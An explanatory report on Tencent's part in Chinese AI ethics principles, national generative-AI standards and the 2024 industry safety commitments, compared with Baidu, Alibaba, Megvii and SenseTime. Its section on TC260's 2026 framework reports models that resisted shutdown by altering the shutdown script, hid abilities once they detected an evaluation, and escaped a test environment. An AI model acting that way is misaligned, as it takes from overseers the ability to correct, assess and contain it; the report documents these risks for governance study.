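# Tencent's role in Chinese companies' AI principles, standards and safety commitments

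## Which bodies write China's shared AI rules, and what part has Tencent played in them?

Tencent is a technology company based in Shenzhen, China. It runs the messaging app WeChat and a very large video game business, and it trains its own large language models. It has published its own AI principles since 2018, starting with a set called ARCC, and has also been linked to documents that many Chinese companies share. Ministries, state research institutes and industry alliances write most of these shared documents, which include ethics statements with no legal force and technical standards that help officials decide whether a chatbot is fit for public release.

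A company's name can appear on such a document because its engineers wrote a clause, or only because it belongs to an alliance that endorsed the finished text. Tencent's name mostly appears because of alliance membership, though there are exceptions.

Four other companies serve as a comparison. Baidu operates a search engine and the chatbot Ernie Bot. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud computing group, with the payments company Ant as an affiliate. SenseTime sells computer vision software and led China's facial recognition industry in the late 2010s. Megvii, its rival in that market, makes the Face++ system. By 2018 the government had picked Tencent and all of these companies except Megvii as national "champions", each in its own field, the South China Morning Post reported in *China's latest AI champion says technical standards needed for healthy development*. Baidu got autonomous driving,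 Alibaba smart cities, SenseTime intelligent vision, and Tencent computer vision for medical diagnosis.

### Who runs these bodies, and whom they can bind

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) can issue binding rules. It was one of seven state agencies that issued the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services, which chatbot providers in China have to follow. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, publishes papers and tests models, but its papers and test results are not binding.

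CAICT reaches companies through the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). A group of institutions led by CAICT launched the alliance in October 2017, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), and by mid-2019 it had more than 250 regular members, over 125 council members and 29 council vice-chairs. New America, a Washington think tank, thought it looked "pseudo-official". That still seems right, because CAICT is the alliance's secretariat and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, as Wang (2025) reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*.

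Companies have commercial reasons to join the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, describe industry alliances as platforms where local governments, universities and companies work together. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published their brief, adds that the state sometimes uses the AIIA to "pick winners" for subsidies. Membership is therefore weak evidence that a company cares about ethics. The AIIA cannot compel anyone, but it can publish promises for companies to sign, as it did in December 2024 with the AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Tencent among the signers.

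The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) belongs to a different branch of the state. China's science ministry and the Beijing city government announced it in November 2018, with backing from universities and companies. It is a research institute, and its ethical principles are not binding.

TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity. On AI, it works under the guidance of a third authority, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. The CAC can also issue binding rules, and it is listed first among the seven agencies that issued the 2023 measures. It has not rushed to make new binding law since its generative AI rules, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that it instead maintains its influence through TC260's annual framework. TC260's standards on generative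 AI carry the prefix GB/T, which marks them as recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from one. In practice the distinction is less clear, because officials use at least one of these standards in a registration process that is compulsory for many public chatbots.

### The Beijing AI Principles

BAAI released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who headed BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety, led the drafting. The document has fifteen short principles in three groups.

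Seven of them concern research and development. Under these, developers should serve human values and the interests of humanity as a whole, think about ethical, legal and social risks and take concrete steps to reduce them, and keep making systems more robust and controllable. They should also reduce bias, make systems easier to explain and audit, and build open platforms so that nobody monopolises data.

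The group on use has three principles. Users should know enough to operate a system as its designers intended. People whose rights a system affects should be able to give informed consent, and to revoke data and services if something unexpected happens. They should also get training to help them adapt psychologically and technically.

The remaining five concern governance. Zeng and the other drafters wanted caution about applications that could severely affect employment, cooperation across borders to avoid a "malicious AI race", rules that change as the technology does, and more detailed guidelines for particular fields. The last principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), along with strategic designs to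 keep AI beneficial. The principles have no enforcement mechanism. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) counts them among the first guidelines on privacy, freedom and rights in AI from an organisation backed by the Chinese government, but calls them "still vague".

The evidence that Tencent was involved in the principles comes largely from one sentence in a news report. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) names the research institutes that unveiled the principles, along with "an AI industrial league involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent". This league is almost certainly the Artificial Intelligence Industry Technology Innovation Strategic Alliance (AITISA), which appears in the published list of endorsers and is separate from the similarly named AIIA. The list also includes Tsinghua University, Peking University and two institutes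 of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but no companies. It ends in "etc.", so it may be incomplete.

Later accounts left out the league. Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* describes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as individual endorsers. The most likely explanation is that somebody shortened the Xinhua sentence. Even the claim that Tencent belongs to AITISA depends on that sentence, because the endorser list doesn't name the alliance's members.

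There is also no sign of Tencent in the drafting. The published text names only one drafter, Zeng. DigiChina lists Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi among BAAI's corporate backers, and ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) mentions a joint laboratory that BAAI had set up with Megvii. The same dispatch mentions Tencent only as a local partner of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen. Geography probably explains much of Tencent's absence, since BAAI began as a Beijing project and the list of backers also omits Alibaba and SenseTime. A company could back the institute without helping to write its principles, so this evidence doesn't show that Baidu or Megvii drafted them either.

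### The joint pledge of 2019

Six days after the Beijing AI Principles came out, the AIIA published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry. Members and the public had until 30 June 2019 to comment.

The draft has eighteen articles and covers many of the same topics, but it is written as a set of commitments for companies, universities and institutes to sign. Signatories would keep AI systems secure and controllable throughout their life, and make sure that a human can supervise a system and promptly take it over. They would be able to describe and reproduce how a system reached a decision. They would collect personal data only where that is lawful and necessary, with extra protection for minors, and decide in advance who is responsible for harm at each stage from research to operation. Other articles cover ethics reviews, technical standards that make the principles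 measurable, and retraining for workers displaced by AI. The article closest to the long-term clause in the Beijing AI Principles only commits signatories to continue research on the "potential risks" of AI development, and does not mention general AI or superintelligence.

The draft has no penalties. Signatories accept "society's supervision", and the AIIA keeps the right to revise and interpret the text.

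Tencent was one of the AIIA's 29 council vice-chairs at the time, alongside Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. A vice-chair presumably has more say over an alliance's documents than one of 250 ordinary members, but the record shows only that Tencent held the seat. No clause can be traced to the company. New America could not tell from the draft whether all members would sign a final version.

A national expert committee on AI governance published a third set of principles on 17 June 2019. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) lists all eight, from "harmony and friendliness" to "agile governance", and they again call for AI to be secure and controllable. The committee was the only signatory. Three bodies had now published overlapping principles within about four weeks, and Tencent's only documented links to them are an alliance membership and a council seat.

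### Who drafts the national standards

Standards are firmer evidence of who wrote the rules, because a Chinese national standard opens with a list of the organisations that drafted it. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards administration issued three TC260 standards on generative AI, which have been in force since 1 November 2025.

The central standard is SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), or GB/T 45654. Providers must sample a source before collecting training data from it, and cannot collect from it if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or harmful. Assessors then put at least 1,000 questions to the finished model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be free of the 31 listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent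 of the questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

The 31 risks fall into five categories: content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power; discrimination; commercial wrongdoing; harm to other people's rights; and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses like medical information. None of the risks concerns an AI system that escapes human control. The drafters aimed the standard at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and meant it to support the process by which providers file those services with the authorities. Its role in that process gives the standard weight even though it is only "recommended", but the introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the standard, raises doubts about whether officials can enforce its stricter parts, given the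 fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies replace their models.

The two companion standards cover training data and how it is labeled. Under GB/T 45652, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), providers record where their training data came from and draw each type of data from several sources. Under GB/T 45674, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), a person who labels an item may not also review it, and labels meant to make the model safer should make up at least 3 percent of the total.

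Tencent is on none of the three drafter lists. Baidu, Alibaba, Ant, Huawei's cloud business and the video company Kuaishou are on all three. SenseTime helped draft the labelling standard, and DeepSeek helped draft the central one.

Tencent does appear on a drafting list from another committee, TC28, which handles information technology in general. SAMR's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025), or GB/T 45288.2, sets out how to measure what a large model can do, from classifying text to generating video, with at least 200 test items for each ability and an average over three runs. Tencent is credited sixteenth among more than seventy drafting organisations, just behind SenseTime and Alibaba's cloud company. The standard is mostly about capability and covers safety mainly through "harmfulness", one of eight qualities that human raters score from one to five.

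An earlier working group, on national standards for facial recognition, also sat under TC28. It was set up on 20 November 2019 with SenseTime as its leader, according to TechNode (2019). Ding (2019), citing SenseTime's own statement on WeChat, wrote in *Government Asks SenseTime to Lead Plans for National Facial-Recognition Standards* that the government had appointed the company to lead the group. Sixth Tone reported that the group had 27 member companies, including Tencent. The United States had put SenseTime on a trade blacklist the month before over alleged complicity in human rights violations.

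CSIS's *Coming into Focus* treats the group as one of the industry's two large attempts at self-regulation. The other was a set of guidelines that Megvii issued by itself. SenseTime clearly led the group, and Tencent participated, but Tencent's contribution is unknown.

The table compares the five companies. "Not named" means the company does not appear in the published list, but that list is partial, so it may still have taken part.

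| Body or standard | Tencent | Baidu | Alibaba | SenseTime | Megvii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIA council vice-chair, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| BAAI backer | Not named | Yes | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| GB/T 45654, service security (TC260) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GB/T 45652, training data (TC260) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GB/T 45674, data labelling (TC260) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
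| GB/T 45288.2, model evaluation (TC28) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Facial recognition group, 2019 (TC28) | Member | Not named | Through Ant | Leader | Not named |

Baidu and Alibaba drafted all four of the 2025 standards, SenseTime two, Tencent one and Megvii none. SenseTime's record also goes back further. It helped write a white paper on biometrics that the China Electronics Standardization Institute (2019) published with a TC28 subcommittee, and it contributed to the institute's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021). Jeffrey Ding, who translated the biometrics paper, remarked on Megvii's absence from it.

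Both of the standards that list Tencent as a drafter fall under TC28. Two of its closest competitors helped draft the TC260 standards, which cover what a chatbot may say and what data may go into it, but Tencent is not credited on those. Four standards are a small sample, however, and a company can comment on a draft without being listed as a drafter.

### TC260's safety framework

TC260 also writes a broader document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, with editions in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It lists risks and matches them with technical and administrative measures, but has no legal force. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) expected version 2.0 to serve as a technical reference and perhaps a foundation for later policy, partly because so many influential institutions had worked on it. Carnegie gave Alibaba and Huawei as examples of companies named in the acknowledgements.

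TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) covers dangers that are not among the service standard's 31 risks. It describes models that resisted shutdown and altered the shutdown script, models that hid their abilities once they detected an evaluation, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also warns that AI may be starting to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. A new appendix covers the risks of AI agents, and one of the five guiding principles is to keep AI under human control at all times.

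The preface attributes the document to specialist institutions, research institutes and companies working under the CAC's guidance but names none of them, so it doesn't show whether Tencent was involved. Any credit to Tencent would be on the acknowledgements page at the back of version 3.0.

### Safety benchmarks

Two arms of MIIT are building tests for AI standards. CAICT launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and has maintained it since. In 2025, *Abandoned?*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated and called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* partly credits the AIIA, through which CAICT gets companies to take part. The 2026 round extends to AI smartphones, automated tests of agents and a measure of how autonomously AI writes code.

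Tencent's seat in the AIIA does not show that it helped design these tests or submitted a model to them. There is direct evidence that Alibaba has worked with CAICT. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of short factual questions about safety, and nine of the paper's twelve authors worked at Alibaba and two at CAICT.

In July 2026 a research centre under MIIT, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, invited companies and experts to help build the second, newer benchmark, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. It will use automated stress tests with human oversight to score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness, and will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654 has the same number of risks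 and categories, and the centre helped draft that standard, so the benchmark very probably tests models against the TC260 list. If so, the companies that drafted the standard have already helped decide what the benchmark measures. Chen's report did not name Tencent or any other company.

### International standards

Tencent has a clearer role in standards from outside the Chinese system. The World Digital Technology Academy is a non-profit that started in Geneva in April 2023 under a United Nations framework. In April 2024 it published two standards on testing the security of generative AI. Researchers from Nvidia, Meta and other companies wrote the one on applications, and Tencent reviewed it with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Ant and Baidu, according to Feng's *China's Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*. Ant's employees wrote the other, on large language models.

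A third standard, on security in the supply chain of large language models, came out in September 2024. It covers data leaks, tampering with models and suppliers that break the rules. Chen and Feng (2024), in *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft*, list Tencent among the companies that developed it. They credit the drafting and reviewing to experts from the participating organisations as a group, so Tencent may have drafted the standard or reviewed it. None of the three is a Chinese national standard, and none is used in the filing process that gives GB/T 45654 its force.

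## How do Tencent's AI principles compare with those of Baidu, Alibaba, Megvii and SenseTime?

Tencent may have contributed little to the shared documents, but it has written two sets of principles of its own. In late 2018 Pony Ma, its chairman and chief executive, proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Jason Si, dean of the Tencent Research Institute, translated the four words into English as ARCC, pronounced "ark". According to the institute, he had Noah's ark in mind, since AI needed an "ethical ark" to develop safely. Tencent published a second, quite different set, the five Tencent Responsible AI Principles, in April 2026.

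Baidu, Alibaba, Megvii and SenseTime also have AI principles, and the themes overlap heavily with Tencent's. The useful differences are whether a company names anything it will refuse to do and whether it explains who can stop a product. Megvii has the only named ban, on weapons. SenseTime has by far the most detailed procedure.

### What ARCC asks of a developer

Ma supplied four words, and Si's elaboration supplies nearly all the content.

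"Available" covers both access and fairness. Developers should bring AI to as many people as possible, so that it doesn't widen the gap between those who have technology and those who lack it. Training data should be accurate, up to date, complete and representative, and developers should look for bias and remove it. Si suggested doing this through audits, impact assessments and ethics boards. The World Economic Forum's May 2019 article *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* gives the example of Miying, a Tencent system that screens medical images for signs of cancer and refers high-risk cases to doctors.

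A "reliable" system withstands cyberattacks, goes through rigorous testing and protects privacy by design, meaning from the first stage of development. Tencent's self-driving cars, for instance, covered more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before the company got a licence to test them on public roads in Shenzhen. Si also listed digital, physical and "political" security under reliability. *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020), a slide presentation by the Tencent Research Institute, lists "social" security instead of "political", without explaining the change.

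ARCC's "comprehensible" principle is weaker than it sounds. Developers should explain decisions that AI makes or assists "where appropriate", but they need not disclose how the model works. They can decide how much to tell each audience, taking intellectual property into account. The principle also contains ARCC's strongest protections for people whom an AI system has wronged: people should be able to challenge a decision, and victims of harm should get relief.

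ARCC's "controllable" principle requires that humans keep effective control and that a system's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Developers should take precautions so that any future artificial general intelligence or superintelligence serves humanity's interests, a concern also found in the Beijing AI Principles. The World Economic Forum article argues, however, that fear of extinction shouldn't keep people from pursuing new technology. Developers should also define the "boundary of AI application", the most consequential item in ARCC, but Si did not say where that boundary lies.

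ARCC has no thresholds or deadlines, and no named person is responsible for it. Si seems to have accepted this, since he called ethics "just the beginning" and placed it at the light end of a spectrum of rules that runs through standards and regulations to criminal and international law.

### What changed in 2026

The five newer principles appear in Tencent's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report 2025*, and Tencent also has them on its website. In short:

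1. AI should always serve humanity, in line with the company's "Tech for Good" mission.
2. Tencent keeps refining how it manages risks to privacy, data security and fairness, and the risk of misuse.
3. It has a mechanism to identify and respond to risks during research and development, deployment and operation, which includes setting "safety red lines".
4. It tells users what its AI can and cannot do, through explanations or labels.
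5. It contributes to technical standards and works with others on responsible AI.

ARCC describes what AI in general should be like, while the 2026 principles mostly describe what Tencent does, which outsiders could in theory check. For example, they could check whether Tencent has red lines. But the report does not list them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tencent has ever stopped a product because of one.

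The 2026 principles, which shift to corporate risk management, no longer cover general AI and superintelligence, the right to challenge a decision, or relief for victims. They also replace the duty to explain individual decisions with a narrower duty to tell users about the limits of the technology. The report's section on responsible AI does not mention ARCC, and it is unclear whether Tencent still regards that older text as in force.

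The fifth principle most directly concerns Tencent's work with others, and Tencent claims a larger role here than earlier coverage gave it. In the report, it calls itself a "key drafting member" for the World Digital Technology Academy's first standards on large model security, naming both the application standard and the language model standard. In Feng's 2024 account, Tencent reviewed the application standard and Ant employees wrote the language model standard. A reviewer may also contribute text, so both accounts could be true, but "drafting member" is Tencent's own description.

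### The other companies' texts

Each company's principles are easier to understand with its main business in view.

Baidu's highest principle is that AI should be safe and controllable. The company has invested heavily in self-driving cars, and it already described safety as its first principle in developing them when it became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an international group that works on responsible AI. Baidu's chairman and chief executive, Robin Li, has three further principles: AI should give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow "instead of surpassing and replacing mankind", and bring them more freedom, according to a Baidu press release carried by finanzen.at.

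These are aspirations, and one of Baidu's investors asked for more. Federated Hermes' *Baidu* (2025) reports that the investment firm first asked Baidu in 2019 to publish AI principles, after a visit to a self-driving trial. Baidu announced Li's four principles in its 2020 ESG report but did not publish a fuller text, the "Baidu AI Ethics Measures", until August 2024. Federated Hermes welcomed the Measures but suggested adding "no-go" areas, meaning uses of AI too risky to accept. Its account does not record that Baidu did so.

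Alibaba's concerns are those of an online marketplace. Its six principles are to be human-centric, inclusive and honest, safe and reliable, protective of privacy, trustworthy and accountable, and open to collaboration. In *Alibaba's CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on the company's news site Alizila, technology chief Cheng Li used shopping recommendations to explain the problem of fairness. An algorithm that relies on clicks and sales will favour merchants who already sell the most, so Alibaba created a special section for new products and a model that looks for promising items from small sellers. *Building secure, trusted AI* (Ma, 2023) reports that Alibaba introduced principles on responsible AI in January 2023, but it is unclear whether these are the same six or a later text.

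Megvii and SenseTime are facial recognition companies, so they have the most direct reason to worry about surveillance. Megvii released six principles on 8 July 2019: integrity, human oversight, robustness and security, fairness, accountability, and data protection (Megvii, 2019). The integrity principle includes the promise that "we do not weaponize our technologies." The South China Morning Post reported that Megvii's prospectus for a stock market listing had eight core principles. The company's more recent web page, *Responsible AI*, has no specific rules and describes an approach that is "non-confrontational, and action-driven".

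Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, was franker about the commercial motive. He told Xinmin Weekly (2020) that clashes between AI, ethics and the law were "time bombs" that could destroy a company if nobody defused them. He said there were no industry standards or laws to follow when Megvii brought facial recognition to the finance industry.

Of the five companies, SenseTime has published the most on AI principles. SenseTime (2021) said it had issued a code of twelve principles in 2020 with a research institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its latest text, the handbook *AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025), sets out three principles of putting people first, keeping technology controllable, and developing sustainably. It also gives seven design rules, which cover data quality, personal rights, intellectual property, reliability and control, transparency, traceable responsibility, and using AI for good.

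The handbook also sets four successive goals for AI: usable, reliable, controllable and trustworthy. They look a lot like ARCC, but the first goal differs. By "usable", SenseTime means that a system performs well enough for its purpose, whereas Si's "available" is about who gets access. The resemblance alone is poor evidence that SenseTime borrowed from Tencent.

Tencent's 2026 text also reflects its business. Tencent runs consumer platforms with over a billion users and has to deal with deepfakes, impersonation and people who trust a chatbot too much, so disclosure to users is one of its five principles. But a company's business doesn't fully explain its principles. Megvii and SenseTime sold similar products, and SenseTime's published rules are now far more detailed than Megvii's.

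The table compares the texts, using Li's four principles for Baidu because Federated Hermes describes the 2024 Measures only by topic. "None" means the principles have no specific provision.

| | Tencent | Baidu | Alibaba | Megvii | SenseTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issued the text | ARCC: Ma and Si; 2026: the company | Robin Li | Technology Ethics Committee | The company | Ethics and Governance Committee |
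| Human oversight | ARCC: effective human control; 2026: AI serves humanity | AI should not replace people | "Human-centric" | People can oversee decisions and intervene | Effective intervention in specific settings |
| Safety and control | ARCC: rigorous tests; 2026: risk response at every stage | Highest principle | Safety and reliability | Extensive tests and monitoring | Security and robustness at every stage |
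| Explainability | ARCC: explain decisions; 2026: explain limits | None | None, though Alibaba funds research on it | None | Prefer explainable models; disclose limits |
| Fairness | ARCC: find and remove bias; 2026: manage as a risk | Equal access | Inclusiveness | Minimise bias | Prevent bias in data |
| Privacy | ARCC: privacy by design; 2026: manage as a risk | None | Yes | Protect end users' data | Collect only what is necessary |
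| Accountability | ARCC: relief for victims; 2026: none | None | Yes | Auditable systems; prompt correction | Traceable outputs; assigned duties |
| Limits on use | ARCC: an undefined boundary; 2026: unlisted red lines | None | None | No weapons | Change or drop products in the top risk grade |
| Long-term risk | ARCC: general AI and superintelligence; 2026: none | AI should not surpass people | None | None | None |
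| Internal body | AI Technical Committee | Technology ethics committee | Technology Ethics Committee | AI ethics committee | AI Ethics and Governance Committee |

### A facial recognition sale to the police

None of the principles in the table mentions police customers, and none clearly forbids selling a city police force a system that compares faces on street cameras with a watchlist.

Megvii's ban on weapons would probably not apply to a police camera network, which is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. Megvii would have to test the system, reduce racial and other bias, make it auditable and let a human officer overrule a match. Its privacy principle protects the personal information of "end users", who here are the police, so it does not cover the people walking past the cameras.

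SenseTime has a review procedure that would apply to the sale. The business team files a request on an internal platform, and ethics reviewers grade the product's risk from E0 to E4, based on its likely effects on product safety, individual rights, fair markets, public safety and the environment. The team must redesign or abandon an E4 product. An E3 product can go on sale once it passes a second review, and the reviewers keep checking it afterwards. The handbook does not specify what grade police surveillance would get. It does require developers to respect people's rights over their own likeness and to collect only the personal data they need, which at least covers passers-by.

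ARCC would do the most for a person whom the system wrongly matched. That person could challenge the match and seek relief. Tencent would have to show that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks and decide whether the sale fell inside the undefined boundary. Under the 2026 principles, the sale looks more like a compliance question. Tencent would manage the privacy and bias risks, tell the police, as the user, about the system's limits, and check the sale against red lines that outsiders cannot see.

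Baidu would need to keep the system safe and controllable, and could debate whether mass identification brings people "more freedom". Privacy and accountability would be concerns under Alibaba's principles, but how much those principles restrained the sale would depend on the company's ethics committee, which Cheng Li said should be a "gatekeeper".

### Who applies the principles inside each company

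At Tencent, the AI Technical Committee governs AI projects, assesses their security, and oversees working groups on evaluation, trustworthy AI and recommendation algorithms, according to the ESG report. It is a sub-committee of the group's Technical Committee, made up of the business groups' technical leads for AI. CAICT has said that Tencent has an AI safety governance body, and this committee is the most likely candidate.

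AI is less prominent in the structure that reports to Tencent's board. The ESG working group has five special committees, on user privacy and data security, biodiversity, diversity and inclusion, communication, and supply chains. None is for AI, although "Responsible AI" is one of the thirty topics that the company assesses for importance. The report's section on AI does not describe a reporting line from the AI Technical Committee to the board.

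The committee's membership is a weakness, because the people who lead AI development also govern it. Tencent partly offsets this by having legal, security and operations staff join engineers in reviewing products before launch. It also reports red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm), and it monitors products after release through automated checks and manual samples. Tencent counts more than 700 product uses of AI, but the report gives no figures for how many products these reviews delayed or rejected.

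Alibaba and SenseTime have brought in outsiders. Alibaba announced seven independent experts in technology, law and philosophy for its committee. SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance* describes a committee, founded in January 2020, with outside members whom the board or any two inside members can nominate. Megvii's committee briefs the board, and employees can raise concerns with it in confidence. Yin said the committee was set up in July 2019 and was the first at any Chinese AI company.

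Baidu set up its ethics committee later, in October 2023, as the South China Morning Post's *Baidu names JD.com CEO as independent director and sets up ethics committee* reported. An internal memo put Li Zhenyu, the outgoing head of Baidu's self-driving group, in charge of AI ethics, according to TechNode's *Baidu names new head of autonomous driving in reality check* (2023).

Alibaba has since placed technology ethics in a working group under its sustainability steering committee, according to Alibaba's *Responsible tech for a sustainable future*. The ethics committee apparently still exists alongside the working group, since the University of Hong Kong's speaker biography *Fu Hongyu* (2025) names Fu as the committee's head researcher.

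Outside certification offers some check on these principles. Tencent Cloud holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Auditors can use the standard to examine whether a company has and follows a process for developing, deploying and governing AI. But the certificate belongs to the cloud business, so it isn't evidence about WeChat or Tencent's games. A company with a sound process can also still produce an unsafe model.

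Alibaba's *Business integrity* reports that the company's Qwen models were among the first to earn an enhanced-level certificate under the national standard for generative AI safety. This is presumably GB/T 45654, which Alibaba helped to draft. SenseTime's certificate covers its ethics committee. In January 2025, the company passed a pilot scheme that the science ministry and the market regulator had jointly launched.

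Internal ethics review is also becoming a legal requirement. China's 2023 rules on ethics in science made institutions responsible for reviewing their own work, with outside experts for high-risk cases, as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains. On 2 April 2026, ten government departments issued trial measures for AI, effective the same day. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, by the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), describes them as turning abstract ethical principles into procedures that companies can carry out and others can check. SenseTime already had a graded review that it could adapt. Tencent had an AI Technical Committee and pre-launch reviews, but its latest ESG report covers 2025, before the measures took effect.

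## What did Tencent promise in December 2024, and what has followed?

On 24 December 2024, Tencent and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, a set of six promises that CAICT drafted and published through the AIIA. There is no sign that Tencent helped to write them. Tencent signed through its subsidiary Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems, whereas there is no record of it signing the AIIA's 2019 joint pledge.

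The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the signers under their registered names. Besides Tencent, they were Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, the security company 360, the speech recognition company iFlytek, the business software company 4Paradigm, and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. Four start-ups that develop large models also signed (DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), as did China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Signing therefore did not set Tencent apart from Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime or Megvii.

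Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, considered the Commitments the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* also points out that nobody can enforce them.

### The six promises

Under the first promise, a company names a leader responsible for AI safety, has a specialised team assess risks, and manages those risks from development to deployment. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate" precautions when it releases a model openly. Outsiders could easily check whether a company has a safety team and a named leader. The baselines are much vaguer, because each company chooses its own and need not publish them or hold back a model that falls short. The clause on open release matters to Tencent, which publishes open-weight models (ones that anyone can download, run and modify). A company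 cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so any precautions have to come before release, but the Commitments don't specify any.

The second promise is to have experts red-team models before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A dated test report for every release would be good evidence that a company had kept this promise. However, the promise lets the company do all the testing itself and sets no pass mark. The national standard GB/T 45654 is far stricter on this point because it sets minimum scores.

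The third promise, on data security, is more concrete. Signers promise to look for data poisoning, where someone plants harmful or misleading examples in the training data, and to deal with it promptly. They also promise to encrypt operational data, limit access to it, and stop models from revealing business secrets or users' private information. An auditor with access to the company's systems could check most of this. The public would probably only learn of a failure after a leak.

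The fourth promise extends this to the hardware and software on which AI systems run. Signers agree to carry out regular penetration tests, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also agree to prepare an emergency procedure that assigns responsibilities, and to work out what to improve after an incident. The promise does not specify how often the tests should take place or who should receive reports of the weaknesses.

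The transparency promise is the easiest for outsiders to check. A company should disclose how it governs safety and describe each model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits. It should also warn the public about risks, for example in a model's documentation or the service agreement. A detailed safety report would satisfy this promise, but so might a few general sentences in the terms of use.

The sixth promise, on frontier safety research, limits what companies do the least. Signers agree to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and robots, and to share their findings with the public. A company could publish good research on a danger, release a product that has that danger, and still keep this promise.

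### How the promises compare with the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI developers had made similar promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) compared the two texts for the Carnegie Endowment in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Both include red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for managing safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

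The main difference is that the Chinese text does not commit signers to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Seoul signers have to define in advance which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". If they cannot keep a risk below that threshold, they commit in extreme circumstances to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as MLex (2025) reported. Suppose a developer finds that its new model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon. A Seoul signer should already have decided how much help is too much and what it would do next. Under the Chinese text, the developer would only have tested the model and set some kind of baseline.

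The Chinese text does have fuller requirements for data and infrastructure. Singer also points to its clause on open-source releases, an area where Chinese models are especially competitive. He suggests Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive at a time when it wanted AI to boost the economy and was trying to move on from its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

Singer also argues that the Commitments could carry more weight than most voluntary texts because of the ministry behind CAICT and the AIIA. AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and produced the joint pledge, and he says this work became the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the same happens with the Commitments, Tencent may have signed an early version of its future legal duties. This is plausible because the ministry was involved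 in both the alliance's work and the regulations. But the order of events alone doesn't show that one caused the other, since officials and industry may have been working on the same problems at the same time.

Tencent had not joined the Seoul commitments as of September 2025. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signers. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, which brought the total to twenty. CAICT still counted twenty in September, so no other company had joined by then. Tencent is an investor in two of the three Chinese signers, Zhipu and MiniMax, but that doesn't bind it to their commitments.

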